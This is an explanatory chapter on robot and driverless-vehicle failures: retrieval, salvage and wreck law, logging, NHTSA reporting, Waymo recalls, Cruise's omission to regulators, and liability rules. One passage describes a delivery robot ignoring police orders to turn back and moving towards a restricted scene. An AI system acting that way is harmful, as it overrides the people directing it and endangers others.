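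A company that plans its crews around ordinary days will underestimate how long a mass retrieval can take. The blackout led to at least 63 retrievals. Ten crews taking half an hour per car would clear 63 cars in just over three hours, but if traffic stretches each removal to three hours, they would need about 19 hours. The cheapest remedy for flat batteries is to send cars home from a crowded event while they still have enough charge for a long delay.

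Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for robotaxis, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). San Francisco's mayor asked California to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, share live data with cities, and show through tests that their cars can cope with large events. KQED reports on a bill to improve coordination between the companies and emergency workers. Of these measures, the tests would address the retrieval problem most directly, if they included a traffic jam that slows the tow trucks.

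### The delivery robot at the police scene

In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot was on its way to a customer when it approached an area in Chandler, Arizona, where armed officers were investigating a possible weapons incident. The officers told it to turn around, but it did not respond and continued towards the restricted area. It was still nearby when police set off a stun grenade at a house. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* relays this account from the local television station KPNX.

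Moritz, a legal writer at FindLaw, reports that DoorDash told The Independent the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. The video of Dot moving towards the police is consistent with this if Dot stopped afterwards. But if Dot did behave as designed, the design gave officers no effective way to send it away.

Officers contacted DoorDash, which sent a technician. Libertatea's *Scenă ireală în SUA*, a Romanian account that dates the incident to 15 June, says the technician took manual control after the operation ended and guided Dot up a ramp into a truck. Waiting was reasonable because sending someone in earlier would have endangered them to remove a machine that was only in the way. A better system would let police close an area electronically, so that delivery robots turn back before they reach it. The SFCTA notes that San Francisco already expects Waymo to obey such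 exclusion zones, or geofences, around emergency scenes.

### Who owns a lost robot

An owner who loses a robot normally still owns it, but under English marine insurance law, an insurer that pays for a total loss can take over whatever remains. Depending on the policy, a university that has been paid for a vehicle lost under an ice shelf might have to ask its insurer before recovering it.

A person who finds a robot at sea may be able to claim a reward but can't simply keep the robot. Under the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, people who voluntarily save property from danger can claim a reward. The amount depends on factors such as the value of the property, the danger and the skill involved, and it can't exceed the value of what they save. The convention covers any property that isn't permanently and intentionally attached to the shore, so whether a robot counts as a vessel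 makes little difference to a claim for a reward. To become the owner, a finder generally has to show that the previous owner abandoned the property, and courts are reluctant to infer abandonment from loss alone. In the United Kingdom, finders must report wreck to an official within 28 days, and the owner has a year to claim it.

A salvage claim requires that the property was in danger, which can be hard to judge for robots that are meant to drift. A glider at the surface may look lost when it is only sending data. A fisherman who takes it aboard ends its mission and probably has no claim, because it was not in danger. Owners can prevent some of these mistakes with a label that gives a phone number and explains that the machine is working.

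In the most prominent dispute of this kind, a Chinese naval vessel took a US Navy underwater glider from the South China Sea on 15 December 2016, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The crew of the survey ship USNS Bowditch had been about to retrieve the glider and demanded it back by radio. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" of the United States. China returned it five days later.

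The Chinese explanation would have made a weak salvage claim. The owner was on the scene and objecting, and the convention gives no reward for work that an owner has expressly and reasonably forbidden. It also generally excludes state vessels on non-commercial service. The legal immunity that the Pentagon claimed belongs to ships, so it depends on whether a glider is a vessel, which international law has not settled for small robots. Even if the glider was only equipment, it remained American property.

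### Who has to remove the wreckage

The owner of a disabled robot weighs the cost of retrieving it against what the owner would lose by leaving it, but much of the harm from leaving it may fall on other people. Laws can correct this by making the owner remove the robot or pay someone else to do it. This is usually straightforward on roads, where police can have an obstructing vehicle towed and bill the owner.

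The Nairobi Convention on wreck removal applies when a wreck endangers shipping or threatens major harm to the marine environment or the coast. The ship's owner must remove the wreck, and if the owner fails to, the coastal state can do so and recover the cost. The convention counts submersibles as ships and objects lost from a ship as wrecks, so it could cover an underwater robot. However, its insurance requirement starts at 300 gross tonnes, far above the size of any research robot, and most lost robots are too small and too deep to qualify as a hazard. In Antarctica, the environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty requires operators to take waste batteries out of the region, but they can't do this when the batteries are inside a vehicle they can't find.

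The rules for satellites focus on disposing of them before they fail, since a dead satellite can't move itself. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule that satellites in low orbit must leave it within five years of finishing their missions, replacing a 25-year guideline. Bringing a satellite down from geostationary orbit would take too much fuel, so operators raise it a few hundred kilometres into a *graveyard orbit*. The television company DISH had agreed to raise one by 300 kilometres but ran short of fuel and managed only about 120. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $150,000 penalty, the FCC's first over space debris.

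An operator has to reserve fuel for this final manoeuvre and carry it out while the satellite still responds. That may mean giving up months of revenue from a working satellite, and a small penalty gives the operator little reason to do so. A penalty also doesn't help when a satellite stops responding early, as Galaxy 15 did.

Salvage law has no equivalent in space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite's owner still owns it whether it is in orbit or back on Earth, and the country that registered it retains jurisdiction. A company that wants to remove another country's dead satellite therefore needs permission, however dangerous it is.

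Clean-up costs on the ground can also be hard to recover. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up. It claimed about 6 million from the Soviet Union, which paid 3 million in 1981.

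## Investigating a failure and correcting the fleet

An operator that loses a robot often has others of the same design still working, so it needs to know whether they share the fault. The robot has to record the evidence before and during the failure, because nobody can later reconstruct everything its sensors detected or how its software interpreted the data.

### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it can show | Example |
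|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the robot could have detected | A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout the Cruise crash |
| Internal decisions | How the software interpreted the data | Cruise's software recorded a side impact |
| Software version and settings | Which other robots have the same defect | Waymo's school-bus defect appeared only after one update |
| Commands and the robot's response | Whether the robot did what its software ordered | Autosub3's stern plane stuck as it tried to dive |
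| Messages to and from the operator | What people knew and advised | An assistant wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals |
| Synchronised clocks | The order of events | In Wuhan, whether a stop command or a timeout came first |

Investigators need to take particular care with clocks because the robot and its operator's servers each keep their own time. Suppose a car logs a collision at 10:00:05 and a server logs an assistant's command at 10:00:04. If the car's clock is accurate and the server's is two seconds slow, the command came after the collision and can't have caused it.

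Engineers measure the difference by exchanging messages. The car sends one at time t1 on its own clock. The server receives it at t2 and replies at t3 on the server's clock, and the reply arrives at t4 on the car's clock:

server's lead over the car = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

The formula assumes that messages take the same time in both directions. On Motional's link, which takes 300 milliseconds one way and 80 the other, the result would be off by 110 milliseconds. That error is small compared with the five seconds within which Cruise's staff connected to the car, but not small compared with the 0.78 seconds between the pedestrian landing in the car's lane and the impact.

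### Onboard recorders and transmitted logs

An onboard recorder can store far more data than a robot can transmit, but someone has to retrieve the recorder. If an underwater robot records 10 megabytes a second and its acoustic modem carries 1,000 bits a second, sending one second of recorded data takes about 22 hours. The modem can send a 100-byte summary of the robot's position, battery charge and latest fault in less than a second.

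Air France flight 447 sent 24 automatic maintenance messages before it crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. The messages showed that its airspeed readings had disagreed, but not how the pilots had reacted. Investigators learned this only from the flight recorders, which a search team recovered from a depth of about 3,900 metres almost two years later.

A robot that may never come back should send short summaries whenever it can and keep the full record on board. Ran's team would have learned little even from this, because Ran had no continuous link under the ice. An operator could make such a vehicle return to the edge of the ice and report between stages, but this would use more time and battery charge.

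A driverless taxi's record is easy to recover, but the company usually controls it. The company can make later tampering detectable by giving each log entry a code calculated from the previous one and giving the latest code to an outsider. This doesn't force the company to hand over the log.

### The ethical black box and the binding rules

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an *ethical black box*, a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that records all relevant data, including the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part of its software that does its ethical reasoning. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The standard specifies how to record a social robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions,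 and covers near misses as well as accidents. They offered the draft for discussion, and it is not binding.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* expects such a recorder to show exactly why a robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for software that records a label such as "side impact", but too optimistic for a large neural network, whose internal state may be millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Investigators would instead have to replay the sensor data through the same software version, changing one detail at a time.

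Several binding rules cover data recording in road vehicles. US federal rules set what a car's event data recorder must store, such as speed and braking in the seconds before a crash, but they don't require manufacturers to install one. California requires driverless cars in public service to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum would not have covered the dragging in the Cruise crash, which happened after the impact. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to log when they switch on or off, ask the driver to take over, or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. China has had a mandatory recorder standard for automated vehicles since January 2026.

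The EU's new machinery regulation will extend some of this to other field robots from January 2027. Manufacturers will have to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years. If the safety software can change its own behaviour, they will also have to keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year.

### Two American agencies

NHTSA, a regulator, can order companies to report crashes, investigate possible defects, require recalls and seek penalties. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which the recipients can decline. It has no regulatory power over car companies.

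NHTSA's investigations typically start with a preliminary evaluation, and a deeper engineering analysis may follow. If a recall seems not to have worked, the agency can open a *recall query*. The NTSB normally includes the companies involved as parties to its investigation because they understand their own machines, but this means the company under investigation supplies and explains much of the evidence.

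### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

A company must report a driverless vehicle's crash within five days of learning about it if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing. It must report other crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage also belong in that monthly report if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per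 day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2023 version required a first report on the most serious crashes within one day. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that it also introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. The 2025 order allows five days for all urgent reports. It also added the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports on cars with driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the basic structure survived but some duties became significantly lighter.

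The biggest reporting gap comes from the definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact and actual or alleged damage, injury or death. A stop alone is not reportable, even if the car blocks an ambulance, and this applied to all 1,593 of Waymo's stops in the San Francisco blackout. Driving past a school bus or into a closed lane is not reportable either, unless the car hits something. If a driver swerves around a stalled taxi and hits another car, the crash counts as long as the taxi allegedly contributed to it.

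NHTSA can investigate incidents without a crash, but it has to learn of them some other way. Its inquiry into Waymo and school buses began with a media report, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). When it opened the inquiry, NHTSA (2025) thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

The order doesn't ask for a fleet's total mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential. NHTSA acknowledges that some older data are unreliable because companies confused driverless systems with driver assistance.

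### What the Santa Monica report settles

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its required report five days later. NHTSA then opened a preliminary evaluation.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from 3 March, draws on video from the school and the Waymo. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The student got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large Chevrolet. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph, under the 25 mph limit. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

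This improves on the early account in McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), in which the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. But the NTSB has not yet published when the car detected her, when it began to brake or how fast it was going at impact. McGraw Hill, citing federal officials, puts that speed at less than 6 miles an hour.

If that is right, a small difference in speed could have mattered. Over a given distance, equally hard braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a car that had started braking at the same place from 15 miles an hour would have stopped before reaching her.

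The preliminary report assigns no cause or blame. A 15-mile-an-hour zone ended about 12 metres before the point of impact, but the report doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone, so it doesn't establish whether the Waymo obeyed the lower limit. Even if the car did, the NTSB could still find that 17 miles an hour was too fast beside a queue of cars dropping off children.

### What Cruise left out

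The Santa Monica investigation depends heavily on data from Waymo's car. Cruise's conduct after its October 2023 crash shows what can go wrong when a company doesn't disclose everything it knows.

When Cruise's staff met NHTSA and California officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff meant to let officials learn of the dragging from a video of the crash. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. The first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it.

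Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions for three years. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500.

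These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is little for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more. The company halted driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. A regulator's power to suspend a service probably gives companies a stronger reason to be honest than the fines do.

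A similar omission might still not be obvious under today's reporting order. Companies must update several parts of a crash report when they learn something new, including how the vehicle moved before the crash. Of those parts, only the written account would naturally describe what the vehicle did after the crash, and companies can ask to keep that account confidential.

### From defect report to software fix

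In a recall, a manufacturer formally admits that a product has a safety defect or breaks a safety standard, and promises to fix it. The manufacturer tells NHTSA which vehicles are affected, what is wrong and how it will fix the problem. NHTSA publishes the report and gives the recall a number. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so it doesn't have to notify owners or bring the cars to a workshop.

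Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus recall to a side effect of a software update. A long-standing feature made Waymo's cars avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

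Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after the fix was complete.

The other recalls took different courses:

| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Known incidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before the bus's signals ended | 12 police citations, no collisions | New software by 17 November 2025 |
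| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing for deep water on faster roads without stopping | One | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed lanes at speed | 13 | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed lanes and continuing | 11, no collisions | No freeway driving for now |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving on after losing sight of an officer | One collision | New software by 6 November 2026 |

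Waymo's flood filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), includes only an interim remedy. In its reply, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The June recall also began without a finished remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). The 2 July version of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes software that recognises construction zones better, slows down in them and gives them more weight against other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update.

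A collision in May 2026 led to the manual-control recall. A Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer's signal, but drove on and hit another vehicle after crossing traffic hid the officer, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. The Cruise car made a similar error when it drove off after losing track of the pedestrian. Both cases are a reason to test what the software does when a person it needs to track disappears from view.

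### What shows that a fix worked

Installing an update on every car completes a recall, but it doesn't prove that the update fixed the defect. Engineers can replay the recorded incidents with the new software, then vary details such as the school bus's position. They also need to repeat older tests, because the school-bus defect came from an earlier update. Waymo mentions "successful validation" in its school-bus filing but gives no test results.

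The next check is how often the incident happens on the road. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly 1.6 a week. Even if the update had no effect, there would have been about a 4% chance of two weeks without a citation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, Waymo would have needed about 18 school weeks without a citation.

According to NHTSA, which opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, most of the school-bus incidents in its investigation happened after the update was complete. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if 20 incidents had occurred in the 8 weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have dropped from 2.5 to 1. Some later incidents may also have had causes that the update could not have prevented,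 such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin.

Reuters reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because few school buses run in summer and a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation. The first incident in Waymo's filing led to no citation. School districts provide a more independent check, and those in Austin and Atlanta documented 19 and 6 violations, respectively.

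The construction-zone incidents are harder to assess because they came in clusters. All 13 happened on three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. One badly marked closure can affect several cars, so a few weeks without incidents after the update might only mean that no similar closure had occurred.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo restricted its cars further on 6 November, but three entered a construction area on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

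The June software didn't make Waymo's cars reliable around closed lanes, though it may have corrected the particular errors Waymo had found. A complete freeway ban is much easier to verify, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. To justify lifting the ban, Waymo should publish how many closures its cars encounter and how many they handle correctly. Total mileage would be weak evidence, because most miles contain no closure.

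### Much less is public about other robots

Outsiders can criticise Waymo's fixes because the filings give dates, vehicle counts and causes. Nobody has to publish comparable records for most ocean robots. Operators or outside researchers chose to publish the evidence on Autosub, Spray and the European gliders. A company that loses a survey vehicle can keep the loss secret, even if other owners use the same battery or seal.

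Inspection robots usually work on private sites. A serious accident may have to be reported to a workplace or nuclear regulator, but a stoppage in a corridor normally doesn't. The detailed list of faults from the JET reactor came from a research team with an interest in publishing, while a commercial supplier has more reason to keep its faults private.

Operators of small drones in the United States must report a crash to the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The rule doesn't cover a drone that loses its control link and lands undamaged in a field, even though the same fault over a street could injure someone.

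NHTSA's order covers some delivery robots, because it applies to companies that the agency has formally served. The April 2025 list includes Nuro and Refraction AI, which have both built delivery vehicles for roads, but not DoorDash, which introduced Dot later that year. Even if DoorDash had been on the list, it would not have had to report the incident at the police scene in Chandler, since the robot apparently hit nothing.

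## Who is legally liable for the harm

Even when the cause of a robot's failure is known, a court still has to decide who owes compensation for the harm and on what grounds, because several companies usually build, run and service the robot. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product, however careful it was. Under *operator liability*, whoever runs a machine must pay for the harm it does, even if nobody was careless and the machine had no defect.

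### A walker, a worn sensor and a software update

In an invented case, a surveying firm uses a wheeled robot to measure erosion along a public hill path. The manufacturer sold the robot in March 2024 to a leasing company, which still owns it. A workshop services it. Another company writes the software that detects obstacles, and the manufacturer installs the latest update in October 2027. Later that month, the robot enters a valley without radio coverage and hits a walker. She breaks a leg, which costs her €60,000 in treatment and lost wages.

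The robot's laser sensor could detect a person 15 metres away when it was new, but wear had reduced this to 3 metres. The robot was travelling at 3 metres a second, and its brakes slowed it by 1 metre a second every second, so it needed 4.5 metres to stop. It was still moving at about 1.7 metres a second when it reached the person. The old software limited the robot to 2 metres a second whenever the sensor's range dropped, and at that speed it would have stopped in 2 metres. A software update removed this limit by mistake. Either a new sensor or the old software would have prevented the accident, so each of the companies can blame another.

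| Party | Main duties | Question after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design and test the robot, warn of its limits, correct dangerous defects | Did it test the update on robots with worn sensors? |
| Software supplier | Write software that suits the machines it will run on | Why did the update remove the speed limit? |
| Operator (surveying firm) | Plan safe routes, withdraw an unfit robot from service | Why did it send the robot where nobody could stop it? |
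| Maintainer (workshop) | Inspect parts competently and replace them on time | Did it miss the wear, or report it and get no reply? |
| Owner (leasing company) | Supply a safe machine, pass on warnings and recalls | Did it forward the manual's advice on replacing sensors? |

One company may have several of these roles. Waymo owns and operates its taxis and develops their software, so an injured pedestrian would have one obvious company to sue.

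Maintenance can matter as much as the software. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes an automated lorry that leaves its depot with mud on a sensor and later fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would ask whether the driving system malfunctioned and why anyone let the lorry leave with a dirty sensor.

### What the walker has to prove

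| Ground | What she must prove | Whom she can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury | Any of the five |
| Strict product liability | The robot or its software was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The manufacturer, and often the software supplier |
| Operator liability | The robot injured her while the defendant was running it | The operator, where a law provides for this |

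Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A defendant is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a new sensor costs €1,000, and the worn one has a 4% chance of causing a €60,000 injury over the next year. The expected harm is €2,400, so not replacing the sensor would be negligent. In a fenced quarry where the chance is only 0.1%, the expected harm is €60, and it might be reasonable to wait. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, but they weigh similar considerations.

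The walker's main difficulty would be getting evidence, because the companies hold the service records, test results and robot's logs. She may also find that nobody was negligent. If a competent inspection would not have revealed the wear and the update had passed every reasonable test, her negligence claim fails even though the robot ran into her.

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. If a company's remote assistant wrongly tells a driverless taxi that a school bus has no active signals and the taxi then hits a child, the family can usually sue the company as well as the assistant. But a robot isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't make the company liable for every mistake the robot makes by itself.

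Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that the robot was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) describes three kinds of defect claim in American law. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a wrongly wired sensor. A *design defect* affects every robot built correctly to that design. A *failure to warn* claim concerns risks that the manufacturer didn't tell people about.

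The worn sensor is not a manufacturing defect, since sensors wear out. But a robot that drives at full speed when it cannot detect people more than 3 metres away probably has a design defect. The old software shows that a safer design was possible, which helps the walker because American courts often ask whether a feasible alternative existed. She might also have a failure-to-warn claim if the manual didn't include the sensor's working life.

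The surveying firm might argue that it provides a service rather than a product, and that the walker therefore has to prove negligence. Legal 500 reports that American courts have become more willing to apply product liability to software and to robots that companies supply as a service, with remote monitoring and updates.

Holding the operator liable would be easiest for an injured pedestrian. In Germany, the *keeper* of a motor vehicle, roughly whoever controls it and pays to run it, is liable for injuries it causes without proof of fault. But the rule has long exempted vehicles that can't exceed 20 kilometres an hour. Sozialticker's *Neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (2026) reports that German legislators removed e-scooters from this exemption in September 2026, partly because injured people often couldn't identify the rider of a rented scooter or prove fault.

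The survey robot's top speed is about 11 kilometres an hour, so it could still be exempt. German law withdraws the exemption from vehicles using a legally recognised autonomous function, but that category is for road vehicles and may not include a robot on a hill path. The walker faces the same difficulty as someone hit by a rented scooter, because the robot has no driver she could identify. There is a good argument for removing the exemption for unattended robots too.

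### The Tesla verdict: shared blame with a driver present

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

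In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Legal 500 gives $329 million, which appears to be the award before the jury's division of fault reduced it, because Tesla's $42.6 million in compensation is 33% of about $129 million, and the punitive damages make up the other $200 million.

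The verdict is not final. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (Insurance Journal, 2026). The claimants told the court that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla blamed the crash on the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

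In *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports Tesla. It objects to any duty for carmakers to adopt non-standard features and calls the punitive damages excessive. The objection to punitive damages matters more to the size of the award than to who was at fault, since they make up 82% of what Tesla owes. If the appeal court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million.

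The case is a limited guide to unattended robots because McGee was supposed to supervise the car. Much of the dispute concerns whether Tesla's claims about Autopilot encouraged him not to. A driverless taxi company couldn't blame an inattentive driver, although it could still blame a maintenance firm or another motorist. Legal 500 advises robot companies to check any marketing that calls a machine "autonomous" or "safe around people", because injured people can use such claims against them.

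The division of fault would also matter to the walker in the hypothetical example. If a court held the manufacturer 33% responsible and ordered it to pay only its own share, she would receive €19,800 from it and have to seek the other €40,200 elsewhere, which would be harder if the workshop had little money.

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) would often let an injured person claim full compensation from the manufacturer. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still applies to older products.

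Both directives impose strict liability, but the new one explicitly defines software as a product, whether sold separately or inside a machine. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a robot under its control is still liable for the robot.

The hypothetical robot went on sale in 2024, so the old rules normally apply even though the accident happens in 2027. Under those rules, the manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the robot. The manufacturer could use this defence if an update installed three years later introduced the defect.

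The walker could try to bring her claim under the new directive with two plausible but untested arguments. Since software is a product, she could argue that the update was a new product that reached the market in October 2027. She could also argue that the update was a *substantial modification* of the robot. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Removing a safety limit might qualify. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

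Now suppose the manufacturer had sold the same robot in January 2027 and the accident happened in 2030. The new directive would certainly apply. The manufacturer could no longer avoid liability by pointing out that the update came after the sale. It would remain liable for defects in software, updates and digital services under its control, and for failing to supply updates the product needs to stay safe. A manufacturer that can supply updates is treated as having control, so ignoring a known software defect would not end its liability.

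The same rule does not cover ordinary wear. If the sensor was sound when the robot left the factory and the manual gave a reasonable replacement date, responsibility for its deterioration falls mainly on the workshop, the operator and perhaps the owner. But the defective update also caused the injury, and the directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce its liability because someone else contributed. The manufacturer would owe the walker the full €60,000 and could then try to recover part of it from the workshop under national law. A court could reduce the award if the walker was partly at fault, for example by stepping in front of the robot as a joke.

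The manufacturer may also have the defence that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would probably fail here, because a simple test with a worn sensor would have shown that the robot no longer slowed down. The defence could be stronger for a fault that appears only after a robot has learned from years of data. Countries can restrict or exclude this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland will continue to exclude it.

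The directive protects people, not businesses. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes. Loss or corruption of data is covered only if the data is not used professionally at all. The directive does not cover the defective product itself. The University of Gothenburg therefore couldn't use it to recover the cost of a submarine like Ran, but the walker could claim for her broken phone.

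### Evidence and deadlines under the directive

The walker still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and the date of the update, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the robot's log were millions of lines of numbers.

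The court must presume that the robot was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, a court may presume either one once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can't hand over data that the robot never recorded, so a missing log might not trigger a presumption. Rules requiring robots to keep records therefore support the right to disclosure.

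Germany will go further by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). The walker could seek the software supplier's test records without suing it. If the supplier refused, the court could impose penalties but would not presume that the robot was defective. An independent expert can examine secret material such as source code, and the other side's access is initially limited to its lawyers.

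An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. They lose the claim ten years after the robot first reached the market, unless they have already sued. This limit is 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Someone injured by a robot in its twelfth year may therefore have no claim under the directive, however serious the defect. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but a routine update doesn't. Operators often want expensive field robots to last as long as possible, so the limit could matter more for these robots than for household products.

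### How far countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, and many will probably miss the deadline. Less than four months before it, the law firm Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, so at least four countries have now finished.

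Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as having finished adopting the directive by early November. Reed Smith's count is more convincing on Lithuania because it gives the act's number and the date parliament adopted it. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Great Britain keeps a 1987 law that the Law Commission is reviewing.

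The delay could affect claims because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company if it hasn't been adopted into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for being late, but neither helps the walker as much as a national law that gives her disclosure and the presumptions.

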